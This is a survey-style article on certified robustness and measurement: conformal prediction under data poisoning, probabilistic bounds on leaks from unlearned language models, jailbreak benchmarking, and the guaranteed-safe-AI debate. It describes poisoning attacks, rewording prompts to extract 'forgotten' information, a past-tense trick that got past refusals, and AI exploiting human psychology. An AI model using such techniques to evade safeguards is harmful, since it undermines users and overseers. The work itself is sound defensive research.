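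The experiments start from clean data, but a hospital using the certificates has only the data it received, which may already be poisoned. The proofs still apply, because the clean data differ from the received data by no more than the assumed attack budget, but the two properties swap meanings. If the hospital's prediction set is coverage reliable, every label in it would also appear with clean data. If the set is size reliable, the attacker has not removed any label. A doctor who fears a missing diagnosis therefore needs size reliability.

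### Keeping the average instead

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) protects average coverage when calibration data is poisoned, but lets individual sets change. The method uses the lowest threshold that the clean data could have produced, given that the attacker changed at most k examples. This makes the sets larger but keeps coverage at or above its target. The method assumes that the attacker can flip labels or alter features within a fixed distance, but cannot insert or delete examples. It does not cover training poisoning, which leaves average coverage intact if exchangeability holds.

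The same paper also handles evasion. The earliest method for this applied randomized smoothing to the label scores, averaging them over the noisy copies. In *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) found that its guarantee was flawed in practice, and they repaired it. One problem was that the method ignored the error from estimating the average with a limited number of copies. Zargarbashi and his co-authors correct for this error on the calibration images instead of every test image, which is faster and gives smaller sets.

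Two papers from 2025 aim to further reduce the computation needed for robust prediction sets. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* reduces the robustness calculation to one yes-or-no certificate. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* uses networks that limit how much their outputs can change when the input changes, as *LipNeXt* does, so it can bound the scores directly. This makes robust sets practical on ImageNet and gives worst-case coverage for ordinary sets at every attack strength at once. Neither method addresses the accuracy lost in defending against poisoned training data.

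Work on poisoning in 2026 still uses splitting and voting. Zhang and colleagues describe EnCP, by Yang and colleagues, as another defence that uses this approach to protect conformal prediction from poisoned training or calibration data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops the assumption that one poisoned example always changes a classifier's vote. Instead, it calculates how many flipped labels each classifier can withstand. If the classifiers are robust, splitting the data into a few large parts then gives stronger guarantees than splitting it into many small ones. Larger parts would also reduce the accuracy loss from splitting, but the exact calculation works only for label-flipping attacks on sufficiently wide networks.

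*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends vote counting to text by treating the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word) as a classification. It also bounds how many predictions in a group an attacker can change with one shared budget. The CIFAR-10 certificates instead apply to each image separately, as if the attacker could use the whole budget on it.

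## 2024–2026: bounds on what language models say, and the case for proof over testing

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and therefore to every possible answer. Most applications sample tokens from these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. But most tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token and so produces only one answer per prompt. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) studied what these tests miss.

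Scholten and colleagues gave an example in the slides for their 2025 conference talk. A developer has trained a model to forget the Harry Potter novels. When asked to name Harry's best friends, the model passes the test under greedy decoding by answering "Frank and Sarah", but random sampling sometimes gives "Ron and Hermione".

Such training is a form of machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer reveals chosen information, such as private data or copyrighted text. If the information is a password, leaking it in one answer out of a hundred can do as much damage as leaking it in every answer.

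### Bounding the chance of a bad answer

A language model can give too many different answers to list, so Scholten and colleagues estimate from samples, as smoothing does with noisy copies of an input. They draw n answers to a fixed prompt, score each one between 0 (nothing leaked) and 1 (everything leaked), and compute a confidence bound from the scores. The bound holds for any model, as long as the draws are independent.

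If the score can only be 0 or 1, each answer is a coin toss and the Clopper-Pearson bound applies again, this time from above. When none of the n answers leaks, the bound on the leak probability p has a simple form:

p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n),

where α is the accepted error rate. With 1,024 clean answers and 99% confidence, p is at most 0.45%. With ten leaks among the 1,024, the bound is about 2%.

Graded scores need a different tool. Let F_n(x) be the share of sampled answers that score at most x. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, from 1956, limits how far this observed share can exceed the true one. With probability at least 1 − α, the following holds for every threshold x at once:

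Pr(score > x) ≤ 1 − F_n(x) + √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

The last term stays even if every answer scores zero. With 1,024 samples it is 4.7%, about ten times the binary bound.

| Clean answers | Binary bound at 99% confidence | Lowest possible general bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.45% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.0046% | 0.48% |
| 4.6 million | 0.0001% | 0.07% |

A tester can avoid most of this extra sampling by fixing the threshold in advance, counting every answer above it as a leak, and using the binary bound. Even then, ruling out a leak rate of one in a million takes about 4.6 million clean answers to a single prompt, compared with 2.3 trillion under the general bound.

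The bound also applies only to the next answer. At a leak rate of 0.45%, someone who asks the same question 154 times has an even chance of seeing at least one leak. Each bound has a separate 1% risk of being wrong. For the bounds on 100 prompts to all hold at once with 99% confidence, the tester can divide α by 100, which raises the bound for 1,024 clean answers from 0.45% to 0.90%.

### Tests on older models

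Scholten and colleagues first tested a version of Meta's Llama 2 that other researchers had trained in 2023 to forget Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. The greedy answers appeared to contain no leaks, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the leak probability was above 10%. With too few samples, the bound can be high even if no answer leaks. With 1,024 samples, it reaches 10% only if about 80 answers leak, so for those questions the model gave the supposedly forgotten answer at least one time in 13.

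They also used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, whom a model cannot know from anywhere else. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording reappears in the same order. After unlearning, the greedy answers of Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, scored between 0.22 and 0.70, depending on which of four existing unlearning methods was used. For two of the methods, the greedy score matched the average over random samples but did not show the spread, which includes answers that reveal much more. The detailed plots, with 1,024 answers each, cover only individual questions.

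The third test used JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, on Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7b, and a classifier rated the answers. In the examples Scholten and colleagues plotted, sampled answers were more toxic on average than the greedy answer. Over the full set, greedy decoding again underestimated the risk. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the measured rates can't be applied to current systems, but a gap between greedy and sampled answers can arise in any model that samples.

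To reduce leaks, Scholten and colleagues add a training term that lowers the entropy (randomness) of the model's token choices on questions it should forget and raises it slightly on other questions. They also switch to greedy decoding whenever the model's average confidence exceeds 90%. Together, these changes nearly eliminated the variation in answers to forgotten questions, with little loss of other abilities. Reducing variation only helps, however, if the remaining answer doesn't leak the information.

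Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, instead train the model repeatedly on its own answers, favouring those least like its original answer, until the original disappears. On three models of up to 12 billion parameters, this removed answers more thoroughly than earlier methods for a given loss of ability, although the new answers were sometimes gibberish or made up. They aim only to remove information from the model's outputs, and offer no formal guarantee that the model has forgotten anything. Some researchers consider this use of the word "unlearning" too loose, as in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026).

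Other groups also train models to avoid rare bad answers. Zhao et al. (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, use a learned sampler to find answers that a reward model rates poorly, then make those answers less likely. Their method balanced average quality and the probability of bad outputs better than standard reinforcement learning did. Researchers could use Scholten's bound to check the result of such training, one prompt at a time.

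### Other prompts, attackers and scoring errors

The language model bound covers only one prompt. It lacks the second step of a smoothing certificate, which turns the vote share at one input into a guarantee for every input nearby. Scholten and colleagues leave nearby prompts to future work.

Cheng, Huang and Wang (2025), in *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning*, showed that slightly rewording a question can make a model reveal information it was supposed to have unlearned. They applied unlearning to Llama-2-7B to remove some of the fictional TOFU authors, then asked for the full name of one born in Kuwait City on a given date. The model gave the wrong name. When they asked for the "complete name of the imaginary author" and wrote out the date, it gave the correct one.

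Cheng and colleagues therefore vary the prompt as well. A second language model rewrites the question, and they keep the rewordings that the unlearned model answers at least as confidently as the original question, because confident answers tended to leak more. They then sample several answers to each rewording. This uncovered more leaks than sampling from the original question alone, but it makes the confidence level harder to interpret, because repeated answers to one rewording are not independent samples of how people might phrase the question. At best, the bound covers the rewordings in the test.

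It also doesn't cover an attacker who searches for a prompt that works. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues extend the sampling view to adversarial evaluation in a 2026 paper listed on Scholten's Technical University of Munich page.

Even for a fixed prompt, the bound depends on the sampling settings. In the 2024 experiments, the model sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together make up 90% of the probability, and answers in the unlearning experiments stopped after 64 tokens. A leak that begins with a less likely token or after the 64th could not appear in the test, but it could still reach a user whose software has other settings.

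Finally, the guarantee assumes that the scoring function recognizes every leak. ROUGE-L can fail to do so, as in the example of the author from Kuwait, where the reference answer repeats most of the question before giving the name. A model that copies this sentence but invents the first names reproduces over 90% of the wording, while one that gives only the correct name reproduces less than 20%. For harmful content, the scoring function is usually another model. If it misses half of the harmful answers, the bound on their true frequency doubles, and the tester may not know how many it misses.

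### Scholten's position on testing

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) also make unreliable judges a main complaint in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. Scholten is the second of seven authors on this position paper, which is the closest thing he has to a public statement on safety research. It cites evidence that language model judges are often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Companies may also change the models used as judges, so later test results may not be comparable with earlier ones.

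Schwinn and colleagues fear that language model research will repeat the history of image classifiers, where later attacks broke more than 50 published defences. Image researchers at least agreed on what counted as a successful attack. With language models, people disagree about what is harmful, and nothing limits how far an attacker may change the prompt. Automatic attacks were also weaker than human ones in early 2025, which made models look more robust than they were. An attacker with no limits can always fool an image classifier, so researchers know a test is faulty if such an attack fails. This check no longer worked for language models, because even unlimited attacks failed without a lot of manual work.

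Schwinn and colleagues call certification a rigorous way to measure robustness, but they do not expect it to solve this problem soon. Large models and the complexity of language increase the computation certificates need and widen the gap between what certificates prove and what attacks achieve. The researchers conclude that this makes reliable testing even more important. The paper therefore does not support replacing testing with proof, although several of its authors have worked on certificates.

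The paper proposes narrower tests whose results anyone can check. One could test whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which are easier to detect than harm in general. In another, researchers could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. They would then know that a successful attack exists, and could measure how close each method comes to finding it. This second test would suit Scholten's bound well because a program can look for the exact key without a judge. The paper also asks academics to work on open models, score different harms separately and share leaderboards.

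Schwinn and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that simple tests can miss real attacks. For example, people discovered without any automated search that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past most leading models of the time. Another is that real systems surround the model with filters, which tests of the model alone don't cover. The first objection also applies to certificates, since a threat model simplifies the attacker in the same way.

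### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees to do much more. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they propose that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. Their design has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI's outputs against both. They argue that testing alone is inadequate because nobody can test every input and every future situation.

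Max Tegmark goes further in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, where he proposes making artificial general intelligence illegal unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds, just as companies may not sell drugs without them. The comparison fits Scholten's bounds better than it fits formal proof, because the evidence for a drug comes from trials on a sample of patients.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, argued in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. He added that using a world model doesn't solve the problem, since someone must then show that it matches the real world. Andrew Dickson argued similarly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that a prover would also need very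 accurate data about the starting conditions. Dickson took advocates to be promising a failure rate of zero, but Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the specification may allow a certain probability of harm.

In early 2025, Nora Ammann argued in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be vague as long as everything it implies is true. It might imply that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the exact value, and a proof based on it would still hold. Smoothing certificates use the same logic, since they assume the worst classifier that fits the votes. But a smoothing proof needs only the distribution of the noise, which the defender chose. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and dismissed the idea that useful models of this kind are feasible. Another commenter asked how anyone would write such a model of human psychology,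 which an AI might learn to exploit. The replies on the page do not resolve this question, which is the hardest in the debate for a chatbot.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, agreed in the same comments that directly verifying today's large models is probably impractical. He instead wants a "gatekeeper" system in which the AI must supply a proof with each solution, and a simple program checks the proof before the solution can take effect. Hatfield-Dodds had ridiculed the idea of proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to humans. Omohundro replied that the machine would only have to prove that a sequence is on a list approved by a biosafety board. A proof could realistically show this, but the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

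Omohundro also expected AI to make formal proofs much easier to produce, and AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of major theorems. This helps with the verifier but not much with the world model, because a proof checker cannot check whether the assumptions are true.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2026) proves that, under strict definitions, a system cannot be accurate (it never makes a false claim), trusted (people assume it is accurate) and human-level (it always matches or exceeds human ability) at the same time. A system can still be accurate and trusted because it may decline to answer, but it would have to decline some problems that people can solve. The result does not rule out systems with a small, bounded error rate.

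Developers still rely mainly on testing. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes testing as a search for examples of unsafe behaviour, which developers can then patch. A proof would first need a formal specification of the behaviour to rule out, and no one has yet written one for deception that a verifier could check.
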